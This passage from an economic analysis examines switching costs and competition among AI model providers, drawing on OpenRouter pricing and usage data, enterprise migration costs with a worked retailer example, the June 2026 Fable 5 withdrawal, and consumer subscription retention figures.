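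Demirer and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Because the parameters are the same, a price difference between these hosts can't reflect a better model. The data include 32,539 daily observations of the tokens each host processed for each model and the price it charged. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, and comparing only hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. It also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected a model on a particular day, such as a burst of publicity.

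This estimate is surprisingly low for hosts selling the same model. Under the markup rule, a host whose customers were so reluctant to leave would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its cost, which is implausible for companies that may have twenty competitors. One reason for the low estimate is that the hosts differ. Some are more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and they also differ in reliability and in how they handle customers' data. Another reason is that the estimate measures responses to day-to-day price changes, and customers who ignore a small discount for a day may well switch if it lasts all year.

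Other problems could push the estimate up or down. Unless a customer asks for a particular host, OpenRouter's software chooses one partly by price, so some of the measured response to price comes from the software, not from customers. Busy hosts also slow down, which deters customers regardless of price.

The method can't use closed models, which cost the same from every authorised seller, so none of this measures whether customers would leave Claude for Gemini. In principle, people should switch hosts more readily than models, because a new host gives them the same answers. This would make 1.1 a ceiling on the short-run elasticity between open-weight models. But it doesn't measure how customers respond to a price gap that lasts for months, which is what matters for whether a company can keep a high margin.

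The economists use the number to address a narrower question, whether cheaper tokens lead people to spend more on tokens in total (the Jevons paradox). They conclude that this probably doesn't happen in the short run. The published version of the study appeared in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract, reprinted by the journal's managing editor, Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, keeps the 90% price gap and the findings on differentiation but doesn't mention elasticities.

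### Paying more for a lower score

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studies the same gap between price and use from the buyers' side. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens used on OpenRouter and 96% of the spending. They cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models by the paper's weekly average, and eight times as much over the whole summer ($1.86 against 23 cents per million tokens). On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

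Some customers were paying more for a model that scored lower on benchmarks. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 0.52 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.46. Qwen cost 18 cents per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more. Nagle and Yue find that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

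They then calculate that if every user of a closed model switched to a cheaper, higher-scoring open-weight model wherever one existed, average prices would fall by about 70%. Across the whole market for model use through APIs, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year. This total assumes that OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, is typical of the rest, and that the benchmarks measure everything buyers want. It is better understood as the amount of spending that price and benchmark scores don't explain.

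Nagle and Yue's explanations include qualities the benchmarks miss, the cost of adapting software, the wish for a supplier that can be held liable, and fears about models from China. Some managers wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors. Others may not have noticed that better models exist. Customers could have made part of the saving by switching to some newer closed models that were both better and cheaper than the ones they used. This supports the last explanation, because reluctance to use open-weight models doesn't explain why they didn't switch.

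Companies may also use open and closed models for different jobs. The payments company Ramp (2026) finds in its own data that companies' spending on AI infrastructure, which includes computers for running open-weight models, rises in proportion to their spending on closed models, and suggests that the two may be complements. That would explain why cheap models haven't replaced expensive ones. But a company that is enthusiastic about AI will probably spend more on both, whether or not one kind of model could do the other's work.

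### The move to open-weight models in 2026

The split of OpenRouter traffic between models changed quickly in the first half of 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates how much went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table gives these estimates in trillions of tokens a week, with the rest of the traffic calculated by subtraction.

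| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US companies | All other models | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Over those eighteen months, use of the four companies' closed models grew almost forty-fold, nearly tripling in the last six months, but they lost share because use of other models grew far faster. They received about 61% of the tokens that OpenRouter added during 2025 and 17% of those it added in the first half of 2026. Taboga warns that his figures aren't directly comparable with the 80% from Nagle and Yue, which covers closed models from every company. But in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz counts open and closed models separately and finds that 69.1% of tokens go to open-weight ones, so closed models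 have clearly lost share.

Tokens are an imperfect measure of business, though. If summer 2025 prices still held and every model from other companies cost the same as an open-weight one, the four companies would collect about 70% of the money from 23% of the tokens. That is still far below the 96% that closed models took in 2025. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that the models with the most tokens on OpenRouter are now open-weight, while revenue is concentrating in closed ones.

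Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. A customer who moved a job from the median model to Kimi K3 would use roughly twice as many tokens for the same work.

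Some customers did move. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy shifted all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But total figures don't separate customers who switched, as Lindy did, from new customers who had never used Claude.

### Why router customers are not typical

People sign up for a router because they want to change models easily. They tend to be developers at young technology companies, and programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens in the December 2025 study. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and model ability. The data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and people using ChatGPT or Claude's own app. The same study predicts that businesses will switch more slowly once they have tested and approved a model for their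 own systems.

Nagle and Yue use this selection to strengthen their case. If even the customers most willing to experiment paid six times as much for closed models, everyone else is probably more attached to them. By the same reasoning, the fall to 23% in 2026 overstates how far the whole market has moved. OpenRouter can also lose closed-model traffic without any customer changing model, for example when a growing company signs a contract with Anthropic and stops using the router. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which creates a bias in the other direction.

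### Real differences or habit

Customers may have paid high prices for closed models in 2025 because those models were better in ways the benchmarks didn't measure. Or they may have stuck with familiar names, in which case they would gradually switch as the price gap persisted.

Some of the premium clearly reflects real differences. Voters on LMArena disagreed about which answers were better even without seeing brand names. Many programmers on OpenRouter kept paying for Claude when they could have switched to a much cheaper model by editing a line of code. Use of the four companies' closed models also nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, when customers had more cheap alternatives than ever.

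Habit or inattention is the better explanation for GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen, and for customers who stayed with old closed models when newer ones were better and cheaper. It explains the timing in 2026 less well. The price gap was already about 87% in 2025, and a habit that wore off gradually should have produced a gradual decline. Instead, the four companies' share was almost the same in January 2026 as a year earlier, then fell by 39 points in six months. The open-weight share had even fallen in late 2025, when xAI released a cheap closed model that programmers liked. This looks more like customers responding to the models available, which in the first half of 2026 included open-weight models good enough for much more of the work.

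The two explanations also fit different kinds of work. Router customers already treat models as close substitutes for bulk jobs that many models do well enough, and they send new work of this kind to cheap ones. For harder jobs, especially programming, they have been willing to pay several times as much for a particular model.

A move from closed to open-weight models, however, is weak evidence of whether Claude, Gemini and GPT can replace one another on hard work, which matters more to frontier companies. The swings in Anthropic's and Google's shares in 2025 suggest that the models can replace one another to some extent, but both companies were releasing new models at the time, so the swings reflect both better models and users' willingness to switch. A large price change on one closed frontier model while its rivals stayed the same would be much better evidence, but closed models change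 price so rarely that the OpenRouter record contains few such cases.

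## What it costs a business or developer to change models

For most businesses, editing the line of code that names the model is a small part of switching models. A company that has built a model into its own software also has to rewrite instructions, test the results and approve a new supplier, which can take weeks.

### The steps of a migration

An online retailer might use a model to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. To switch to another maker's model, the retailer has to change the API call, which takes minutes with a router. TanStack's *Vercel AI Gateway*, a guide for developers who use the router of the web-hosting company Vercel, identifies the model by a short text, "anthropic/claude-opus-5". Replacing that text with another model's name switches the model.

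Without a router, the retailer needs an account with the new maker and has to adapt its program to a different API, which takes from a few hours to several days. Many sellers shorten the job by accepting requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reports that this compatibility is often incomplete, with faults such as wrong error codes, empty error messages and unsupported settings. A wrong code may make a program give up too early if it uses the code to decide whether to try again. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that only 6.4% of the businesses that spend on AI used a routing platform in August 2026, although that figure misses companies that run a free router or have written their own.

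The retailer also has to revise its prompts, the written instructions that go to the model with each request. Its staff have probably added a line whenever the old model made a mistake, such as promising a refund too soon. The new model makes different mistakes, so some of those lines are now useless and new ones are needed. Revising the prompts for one application takes days, and a company with dozens of applications may need weeks.

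The retailer can't tell whether the new prompts work without testing them. If it has a few hundred past requests with approved answers, and a program that scores new answers against them, a test takes about an hour. Otherwise, people have to collect the requests and judge the answers, which can take weeks. The retailer can reuse the tests, so its next migration should take less work.

Applications that use tools take more work to move to a new model. To look up an order, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the retailer's software carries it out and returns the result. In April 2026, only 22% of requests on Vercel's router ended in a tool call, but they accounted for 59% of all tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). Models differ in when they call a tool, how they fill in the details and what they do when a call fails, and an error can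 send money to the wrong person. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that these differences force companies to revise their engineering and design. The work takes days for a simple application and weeks for an agent with many tools. Coding agents also have instruction files and permissions that need rebuilding. In August, Vercel (2026) announced a way to run several makers' coding agents through one interface, which should save some of that work.

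Some customers have a fine-tuned model, which the maker has trained further on the customer's own examples. If the model is closed, the customer loses the fine-tuned version when they switch to another maker. They keep the examples but must pay to train and test a new version, which can take weeks. This cost affects fewer large companies than it once did. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning towards better prompts and sending different tasks to different models.

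The retailer also loses its cached prompts. Sellers store the processed form of text that a customer sends repeatedly and charge much less for reading it again. Another model can't use the stored form, so the new seller processes the text once at full price. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, storage saves 18 cents, so a single switch costs very little. A router that moves individual requests between models keeps losing the discount, so it saves less than the price lists suggest.

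Finally, the retailer would be sending its customers' names and orders to a new company. Security staff have to check how that company stores data, lawyers have to read the contract, and the purchasing department has to agree a price. In a large firm this can take weeks or months, much of it spent waiting. A new model from the same maker can require another review. Anthropic required 30-day storage of customer data for its model Fable 5, a change that it said "carries real costs for us with customers" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A company can avoid part of the delay by buying through a cloud provider it has already approved.

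### A worked example

Suppose the retailer used Fable 5 in July 2026 and was considering GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, and $5 and $30 for Sol. The retailer sends 2 billion input tokens a month and receives 200 million output tokens. Ignoring discounts for stored text, it pays $30,000 a month for Fable 5 and would pay $16,000 for Sol, a saving of $14,000. Its current bill of $360,000 a year is about a twentieth of the average of $7 million that large companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues spend on models.

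Companies rarely publish what a migration costs, so the days in the table are estimates for one application of moderate size, with staff time priced at $800 a day.

| Work | Staff days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the new API | 1 | $800 |
| Revising prompts | 9 | $7,200 |
| Building and running tests | 10 | $8,000 |
| Adjusting tools and agent settings | 8 | $6,400 |
| Security, legal and purchasing work | 12 | $9,600 |
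| Running Sol alongside Fable 5 for two weeks | – | $8,000 |
| Total | 40 | $40,000 |

Saving $14,000 a month, the retailer recovers the $40,000 in just under three months. But the twelve days of security, legal and purchasing work may stretch over two months. Paying the higher price during that time would cost the retailer $28,000, nearly as much as all the staff time.

A small customer with a hundredth of the tokens would save only $140 a month and would need 19 years to recover the cost of the same 40 days of work. It will change models only if the move costs no more than a few hundred dollars, which means typing in the new model's name, reading some of its answers and assuming the rest are as good.

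The saving also depends on how many tokens the new model needs. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the summer's model releases, reports that GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses about 42,000 tokens, compared with 41,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Sol needed 25% more tokens than Fable 5 for the retailer's work, the saving would fall to $10,000 a month and the payback time would grow to a little over four months.

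The retailer's current supplier may also release a cheaper model. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, and at the $5 and $25 in its own pricing example, the retailer would pay $15,000 a month, less than for Sol. By staying with Anthropic, the retailer could skip the new connection and probably most of the review, so it would recover its costs in under two months even if the prompts, tests and tools took as long as before. Many businesses seem to have made this move. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times article, cites Ramp data showing that businesses were already spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. A customer that has just spent weeks moving to a rival for a lower price may find that it would have saved money by waiting.

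### How many models businesses use

If changing models takes weeks, a company might keep several in use so it can move work between them. In the Azure data that Demirer and colleagues studied, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms using several models in June 2025 sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them, though a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second. The researchers conclude that most of the firms using several models were trying them out rather than dividing their work between them.

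Nearly all of these were OpenAI models, so a firm using two models usually had only one supplier. A firm upgrading from one OpenAI model to the next would also count as using both. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often firms keep a second supplier ready.

Surveys of large companies show much wider use of several suppliers. The widely repeated finding that the share of enterprises with three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% comes from a January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An outside company questioned 100 senior executives at firms in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, but didn't choose them at random. Andreessen Horowitz, which discloses an investment in OpenAI, warns that the sample may over-represent companies advanced in AI. Two random samples of 100 could differ by about 12 points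 by chance, so the 13-point rise is barely outside the margin of error.

The 81% also includes companies that are only testing a model. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production, meaning in their normal operations, and over 63% were either using them in production or testing them. Nearly a third of that larger group were therefore only testing them.

Records of actual use show a similar spread. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that 69% of its customers running language models used three or more (Knowles, 2026, *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*). Those models could all come from one maker, so SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?* (2026) has better evidence on suppliers, from an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 enterprises. The share using Claude and planning to continue rose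 from 21% to 48% in a year, while OpenAI's share fell only from a peak of 62% to 56%. Most of Claude's new customers must therefore have added it without dropping OpenAI.

Vercel's data suggest that teams that send more requests use more models. Teams that sent between 1,000 and 10,000 requests through its router in April 2026 regularly used three models on average, while teams that sent more than 10 million used 35. But Vercel profits from demand for routers, and it counts a model as in regular use once a team has sent it 100 requests in the month. For the largest teams, that is less than one request in 100,000, so many of the 35 may be models they were only testing.

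### How long customers stay with a model

The OpenRouter study *State of AI* grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many were using it in later months, including those who had stopped and come back. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were using it five months later. Later groups left much faster. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, no group stayed in large numbers.

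Researchers from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz compare a model that fits a customer's needs to Cinderella's slipper. They argue that when a model is the first to do a valuable job well enough, customers with that job build their software around it and stay, even after rivals catch up. Later customers find several models that fit and have less reason to settle on one.

Early users may also stay longer because more of them are professionals who use the model every day, while later arrivals include more people with a passing interest. Even in the groups with the highest retention, about 60% of users had left within five months. Some had presumably moved to Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in that period, and others may have left OpenRouter. The share of users who leave one model therefore overstates how many customers its maker loses.

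Some DeepSeek users left and came back. Use among people who started with its R1 model in April 2025 rose again around the third month. One interpretation is that these users had tried rivals and decided DeepSeek suited them better. Switching back and forth would be impractical if each move took weeks of work, so they probably had little to rebuild.

Other customers keep using older models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that customers of companies that host open-weight models were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in late 2025, although Alibaba had released better versions. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still received more requests than its newer V3.2. The study suggests that a version becomes a safe default once it has passed a company's tests and the company has adjusted its prompts to it and brought costs under control. It also cautions that one quarter's data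 can't prove inertia, because that would require following the same customers from one version to the next.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found something similar with closed models. In March 2026 the most common model in its customers' requests was still GPT-4o, almost two years after OpenAI released it. Executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues often said they used older OpenAI models because they continue to "work well enough". For an application that sorts complaints into five groups, a better model may bring no benefit to justify retesting.

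On Vercel's router, by contrast, customers upgrade quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed most of the Sonnet family's tokens within its first full month, even though older versions remained available. Customers don't need a new contract to use a new Sonnet, and many of them are building coding agents, where a better model saves more work than it does in sorting complaints.

Customers can't always keep the old model, because makers withdraw them. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by the time of Datadog's report, which left the model's future in the API uncertain. A company whose model is about to be withdrawn has to revise prompts and rerun tests whichever replacement it chooses. Choosing a rival's model over the same maker's next one adds only the cost of the new connection, the review of a new supplier and handling any additional differences the tests reveal. In the retailer's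 case, the connection and the review come to $10,400 of the $40,000.

Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). But token use on Vercel's router also grew 59% in July, and a team that kept all its old work on Claude and started a large new project on DeepSeek would show a big change in its mix without having migrated anything.

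### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

Customers usually choose when to change models, which makes it hard to separate the cost of switching from their reasons for staying. In June 2026 the US government forced a change on all the users of one model at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for a small group of approved customers. On 12 June it received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from both models. According to Forrester, Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it couldn't cut off foreigners alone. It disabled both models for everyone that day and restored access on 1 July.

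The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a much weaker test of switching costs than the loss of a long-used model would have been. Customers had had it for only three days, and Forrester judged that most enterprises had not yet built it into anything important. On Vercel's router, it had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could return to the one they had used the week before, with their old prompts and an approved contract.

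The OpenRouter traffic collected in *Quantitative Analysis* gives some idea of what customers did instead.

| Week | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The post's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal, so GLM's growth could come from the new model, the withdrawal or both. The post's zeros for GLM in early June must be wrong or rounded down, because its own daily counts put an older GLM model at about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the traffic. DeepSeek lost far more share over the month than Anthropic did. Anthropic's token count fell from its peak in the week of Fable 5's release,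 but at 5.63 trillion in the last week of June it was still about a fifth higher than in the first week, before the release.

When Fable 5 came back, Vercel's customers used it as much per day as they had before the withdrawal, but nine in ten teams using it in July had never tried it before. Vercel concludes that "The work returned; the customers were different." That share doesn't show how many of the June teams stayed away. Fable 5 was available for four calendar days in June and all of July, so newcomers could easily have outnumbered the early teams even if every early team had returned. Fable 5 itself had also changed, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. It returned with a weekly usage cap and automatically passed some coding tasks to Opus 4.8.

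Payment records suggest that customers kept Anthropic as a supplier but may have spent less. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), while OpenAI's share barely changed. That share counts every company that pays, however little, so it can't show a drop in use. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, and then recovered. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's router was 61% in April, 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July, so the June dip may be ordinary variation.

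None of these sources tracks what individual Fable 5 customers used in late June, so it is unknown how many went back to Opus 4.8, moved to GLM or GPT-5.5, or postponed the work. The episode shows that customers can give up a model after three days without visible trouble, as one would expect if they hadn't yet begun the expensive steps of a migration.

Forrester advises companies to prepare for the withdrawal of a model they have already built into their products. It recommends listing every program that is set up to use a particular model and testing a replacement in advance. Vercel's router already does something like this for breakdowns. In April it completed about 3.5% of requests by rerouting them after the first attempt failed. The second attempt can go to a different company running the same model, which wouldn't help if the model itself were withdrawn.

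### Technical and organisational costs

The technical work of changing models involves setting up a new connection and updating prompts, tests, tool settings, fine-tuned versions and stored text. Most of this work recurs with every change of model, including an upgrade from the same maker, but a company can reduce it by investing in good tests and a router. Ramp's economist wrote in May that the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was minimal (Econ Lab's *Anthropic beats OpenAI*). That is reasonable for a programmer comparing coding agents, but not for the retailer, whose software has to issue the right refunds.

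The organisational costs are the security review, the contract, the purchase and the retraining of staff. A company pays most of them once for each supplier. A firm that has approved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needs only technical work to move an application from one to another. This makes the 81% in the survey by Wang and colleagues more important, because even a company that sends 90% of its tokens to one maker can threaten to leave at its next price negotiation if it has already approved two others.

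Approval also favours companies that are already suppliers. In the same survey, 65% of enterprises preferred to buy AI products from an existing supplier where they could, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. Microsoft benefits most from this, because its office software is already in most large firms. Wang and colleagues also found companies buying more finished applications and building fewer of their own. The maker of a finished application chooses the model, does the technical work of changing it, and can switch without its customers noticing. Forrester considers this a risk for customers, who may not know which models their software depends on.

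Management can also speed up switching. Ramp has heard from businesses that now make a cheaper standard model the company-wide default, which reduces the use of frontier models. An employee who likes Fable 5 might never have compared it with anything else, but the firm's technology department can move thousands of employees to a cheaper model in a day.

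## How often paying consumers change AI services

A ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude in a few minutes by canceling one subscription and starting the other. They may lose saved conversations and links to their email, but they avoid the weeks of work that a business faces in rewriting prompts and reviewing contracts. If the leading models are close substitutes, consumers should be among the first customers to switch.

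The most complete data on whether paying consumers switch AI services comes from Egan and colleagues, who studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Each record included the date, the amount, anonymous codes for the card and its owner, and a description that let the economists identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They also knew each consumer's age, income and region. The data doesn't cover free users or people whose employer pays.

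Many people have several cards, so their AI subscription may be on one that the data don't cover. To reduce this problem, the economists used only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). The data came from the payments company Fiserv. One of the economists, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv and says the company didn't direct the study.

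In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four companies; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. People with incomes above $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. Nearly all paying consumers had plans costing $30 a month or less. The Bank of America Institute found a similar level among the bank's customers in February, about 3% of households, according to Michigan Public (2026).

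Most people get less value from chatbots than a $20 monthly subscription costs. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford University working paper, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median answer was $11.40. The mean was $124.50, because a minority values chatbots very highly. The typical person can also get much of the benefit from a free plan.

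### The first year of a subscription

Egan and colleagues found that the four companies kept between 20% and 45% of their customers for a year. The table shows how many new customers out of 100 were still paying at each point. Most of the figures come from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026). The one-year figure for xAI comes from a Chinese report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

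| Company | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Share of six-month customers who stay six more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| xAI | 65 | 50 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 65 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Google | – | – | – | just over 20 | – |

凤凰网 puts Google at 25%, but the economists' own range starts at 20%, so Kitson's figure is more likely to be right.

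AI subscriptions look weak in the usual comparison with Netflix and Spotify, which keep close to 70% of their customers for a year. They look weaker still beside companies that sell software to businesses, for which Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a median of 91%. However, that figure is a share of revenue, not customers, and Lisa notes that the two markets aren't directly comparable. AI subscriptions, even Google's, look good beside ordinary apps with a monthly plan. Only 9.5% of those apps' paid subscriptions were still active after a year, according to figures that Subscription Insider reports from RevenueCat, a company that handles subscriptions for app developers.

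Customers leave fastest at the start. OpenAI loses 23% of new customers in the first month. It then loses about 8% of the remaining customers each month until the third month, 5% a month until the sixth and 3% a month for the rest of the year. This is most likely because some people subscribe to try the product or finish one job and leave within weeks, while those who stay use it regularly. RevenueCat calls the first group a "one-and-done" problem and gives the example of someone who pays for an AI-generated portrait photo and then has no use for the app.

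Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found a similar early drop in most of the ten subscription services they studied, which they don't name. They treated the first month like a trial period and started counting from the second. If the AI figures also start after one month, OpenAI keeps 58% of its remaining customers for the next eleven months and Anthropic keeps 46%.

The one-year figures also cover only people who subscribed by April 2025, because the records end in April 2026. Many of those people were probably curious about products that could do much less than today's. The records can't yet show whether people who joined later will stay longer.

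### Why other panels find more loyal customers

The research firm YipitData analyses emailed receipts from a panel of Americans. Of those paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for it six months later (YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*). This is close to the 82% in the table, which is the share of six-month customers who stay six more months. It is higher than the 55% of new customers OpenAI keeps for six months because YipitData counted everyone who was already paying, including people who had subscribed for years.

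Kitson also reports that the AI companies keep 70% to 90% of established customers, compared with about 95% for Netflix and Spotify, but doesn't give the period. The period is probably longer than a month. A service that kept 90% of its customers each month would have only 28% of them after a year, unless many came back, and OpenAI keeps a larger share than that even of its new customers.

Because new customers leave much faster, a company's overall retention rate depends on how quickly it is growing. Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, so at least two thirds of the April customers had not been paying in January. At Anthropic's rates in the table, a customer base that is two thirds new would keep about 52% of its customers after six months, while one that is a fifth new would keep 68%.

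Other figures are harder to reconcile. Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z's) *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025) used data from Yipit and reported that 68% of ChatGPT's new paying customers and 57% of Gemini's were still customers after twelve months. Both the a16z report and the card data follow new customers over a full year, yet a16z's figure for ChatGPT is 23 points higher and its figure for Gemini is more than twice as high.

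Part of the gap may come from how YipitData decides who is still a customer. For subscriptions without a regular receipt, it counts a person as active for up to 400 days unless a cancellation appears in their email. Anyone whose cancellation the panel misses therefore still counts as a customer at month twelve. If a16z's figures use the same rule, they are too high.

The card data probably have the opposite error, because a person who moves a subscription to a card outside the data appears to have cancelled. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, adds that the records may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so a customer who switches to paying that way would also appear to have cancelled. For ChatGPT, the true share is probably between 45% and 68%.

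Google's retention rate is hard to measure from card payments because Google sells many things and a payment doesn't show which one the customer bought. A charge could be for storage or a film, and mistakes in sorting these charges could push the rate in either direction. Einav and colleagues dropped six services from their own study for the same reason, as the sellers also had many other products.

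Earnest Analytics, which also uses card data, finds that over 89% of paying ChatGPT customers still paid one quarter later and 74% three quarters later, while Anthropic kept nearly 85% for a quarter (Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*). Most other AI tools kept only 20% to 40% for three quarters. The page has no date, so the figures may cover different years from those of Egan and colleagues. Counting by the quarter can also raise measured retention, because someone who subscribes in March, pays again in April and then cancels has paid in two successive quarters. But if new customers join evenly through the quarter, this would raise OpenAI's 65% after three months only to a little over 70%, so it can't explain much of the difference from 89%.

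Earnest also cites work by Dan McCarthy, an academic who studies customer retention. He found that the share of ChatGPT customers who are paying eventually starts to rise as people who left come back, and that more recent groups of new customers stayed longer than average. Some people counted as still paying after a year have therefore cancelled and resubscribed, and some counted as lost will come back.

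### Cancelling is not switching

Egan and colleagues read low retention as a sign of limited differences between the services and low switching costs. That reading is strongest if people who leave one service go to another, but they could also go back to a free plan, start using an account their employer pays for, or stop using AI.

The card data give a rough upper limit on the share of former OpenAI customers who were paying a rival. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four companies and 2.4% paid OpenAI, so about 0.5% paid only the other three. If the typical OpenAI customer had joined six months before, 45 had left for every 55 who stayed, and former customers made up about 2% of all consumers. Even if everyone who paid only a rival had once paid OpenAI, no more than a quarter of its former customers were paying a rival. The limit would be about two fifths if the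 typical customer had joined only three months before, and lower than a quarter if they had joined more than six months before, because more would have left.

So most of the people who stopped paying OpenAI were probably not paying a competitor. OpenAI loses the $20 either way, but for different reasons. A customer who moves to Claude has found a better or cheaper substitute, while one who returns to the free version of ChatGPT has decided that the paid version isn't worth $20 more. The second customer still uses ChatGPT and may subscribe again, and their cancellation isn't evidence about whether Claude and ChatGPT are interchangeable.

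Free plans also limit prices, because a company that raises its subscription price may lose customers to its own free plan even if no rival has a comparable model. The company can reduce this risk by making its free plan less generous, but a rival's generous free plan would then attract more people.

### What happens when a rival releases a better model

New model releases provide more direct evidence of switching. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the other company's customers who start paying the releasing company rises by about 25% that month and 23% the next, according to Kitson. This counts people who paid only the rival the month before and now pay the releasing company. They may still pay the rival too, so some have added a subscription instead of switching.

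The 25% means that 25% more of the rival's customers move than would have in an ordinary month. If 2 in every 100 ChatGPT customers normally start paying for Claude in a month, a new Claude model would raise that to 2.5. The figure isn't a share of all the rival's customers, since a quarter of OpenAI's customers would be 0.6% of all consumers, more than Anthropic's entire customer base in April 2026. Kitson's report doesn't include the ordinary rate, so the number of people involved could be quite small.

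The release of Claude 4.6 in February 2026 seems to have had a much larger effect. Anthropic's share of consumers then tripled to 0.5% in three months, so it must have started at a little under 0.2%. The retention and switching figures don't show how many of the new customers had been paying for ChatGPT and how many had never paid for AI before.

A study of mobile app use suggests that new customers matter more than switching. Researchers at the University of Maryland, McGill University and the University of Southern California followed AI apps worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. Each major release enlarged the whole market, with little sign of one company taking users from another, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). But most app users pay nothing and can add a second app without giving up the first, while paying customers have more reason to choose one. The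 study also ended two months before Claude 4.6 came out.

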